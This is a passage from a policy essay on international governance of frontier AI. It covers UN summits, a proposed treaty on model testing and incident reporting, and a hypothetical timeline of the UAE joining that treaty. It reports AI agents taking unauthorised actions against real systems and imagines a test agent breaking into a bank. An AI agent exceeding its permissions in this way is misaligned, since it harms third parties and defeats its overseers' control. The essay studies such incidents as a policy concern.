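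Interest in AI has grown among world leaders. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

Governments outside the usual drafting groups want different things. Mottley complained that small states often have no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates all signed the September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It suggests an international institution that could convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds, and calls for countries in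 every region to have access to trusted evaluation. These governments endorsed quite a demanding text, although its demands fall mainly on other countries' companies. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Russia and Iran as rejecting joint governance on grounds of sovereignty, and many other UN members as indifferent.

In September 2026, President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 would be a good place to start if the failures that matter are in a few states, since it includes China, India and the United States, but Taiwan and the United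 Arab Emirates are not members.

Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close gaps in their own laws before they agree on which AI capabilities to prohibit. Incident reporting is the obvious place to start, because a country can name a reporting authority and set a deadline without a treaty.

### A data-centre state joins

Suppose the first signers of the Paris Call turn it into a treaty in November 2027, within the year Guterres asked for. Its parties must require an independent test before the release of any model trained on their territory with more than 10^26 operations. They must also require serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours, the deadline EU law sets for data breaches, and share the reports with one another. The United Arab Emirates, which was not on the first lists of signers, then applies to join under a procedure modeled on the Budapest Convention's.

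| Date | Step | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | The Emirates applies with a draft law | The draft does not reach the financial free zones, which have their own civil and commercial law |
| June 2028 | The parties invite it unanimously | One party blocks the invitation over an unrelated dispute |
| February 2029 | The law takes effect and a reporting office opens | The law sets no deadline or penalty |
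| 10 March 2029 | The Emirates hands over its instrument of accession | Data centres still do not know who their customers are |
| 1 July 2029 | The treaty binds the Emirates | Developers rush to release models before this date |
| October 2029 | The first serious incident occurs | Nobody is sure who has to report it |
| 2031 | The first peer review takes place | Examiners see the law and the office but not the servers |

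This timetable is optimistic. It takes 18 months from application to membership, and Brazil needed nearly three years to join the Budapest Convention.

The Emirates would start with 32 provisions on general-purpose AI, by Schwab and colleagues' count, but none covers the reporting of serious incidents, where the treaty matters most. Only two are binding, both data protection rules in a Dubai financial free zone. In June 2026, however, the country set up a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data with enforcement powers, which most AI bodies in the sample lack. The central bank's AI guidance also works much like law, because a bank that ignores it risks its licence, but the central bank has no authority over data centres.

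An entry test should catch the missing deadline and the free zones. It would help much less if, in October 2029, an American company were testing an AI agent on rented servers in Abu Dhabi and the agent broke into a bank in Barbados. This is plausible. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during ten test runs.

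The data centre's operator can see electricity use and network traffic, but perhaps not what the agent did. The agent's developer knows more, but its government has not joined the treaty. If the Emirati law requires developers to report, the new authority has to enforce that duty on a foreign company, and its strongest threat is to cut off the company's servers, which would mean losing a large customer. If the law requires operators to report, they may truthfully say they saw nothing. The bank may be the first to notice, but if Barbados is outside the treaty, the bank's report may never reach Abu Dhabi.

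The law could deal with much of this in advance by making both the operator and the developer responsible, and by requiring customers to accept that responsibility in their rental contracts. The parties could also let non-members submit reports. In 2031, examiners should ask for the log of reports and compare it with incidents known to other countries, because an empty log would be reassuring only if nobody else had recorded an incident on Emirati servers.

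### Where the older agreements are a poor guide

The 18 months in this example are short for a treaty, but AI can change a lot in that time. Anthropic alone has revised its safety policy several times in 2026. A testing threshold in a treaty's main text could be out of date before it bound a later joiner. The parties could put thresholds in an annex that is easier to amend. States that only use AI could also follow the rules as adherents from the day they sent a letter, and accede later.

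Companies have a larger role than they did in the older regimes. The bribery convention also regulates companies, but prosecutors can understand a bribe without the suspect's help. In AI, the developers often know more about the risks than the officials who supervise them. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 of which rely at least partly on self-assessment. However, there are only a few frontier developers, so regulators could watch them far more easily than the thousands of exporters that might pay a bribe.

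Verification is probably the hardest part. A satellite picture of a data centre won't show what the computers inside are doing. Researchers are working on chips and cryptographic methods that could confirm how much computing a training run used without revealing the model. No law in Schwab and colleagues' sample requires these tools. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres warned in September 2026 that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated and unverifiable.

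Late accession may also do more harm with AI than with nuclear technology. A country that tightens its export controls can still stop the next shipment of centrifuges, but once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them and no later treaty can recall them.

Governments also disagree about the danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that many states that signed nuclear treaties can be assumed to have believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. It predicts that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI will hold a similar conviction. That may be true of the states that draft the agreement, but a government that joins ten years later to get access to chips might not share it.
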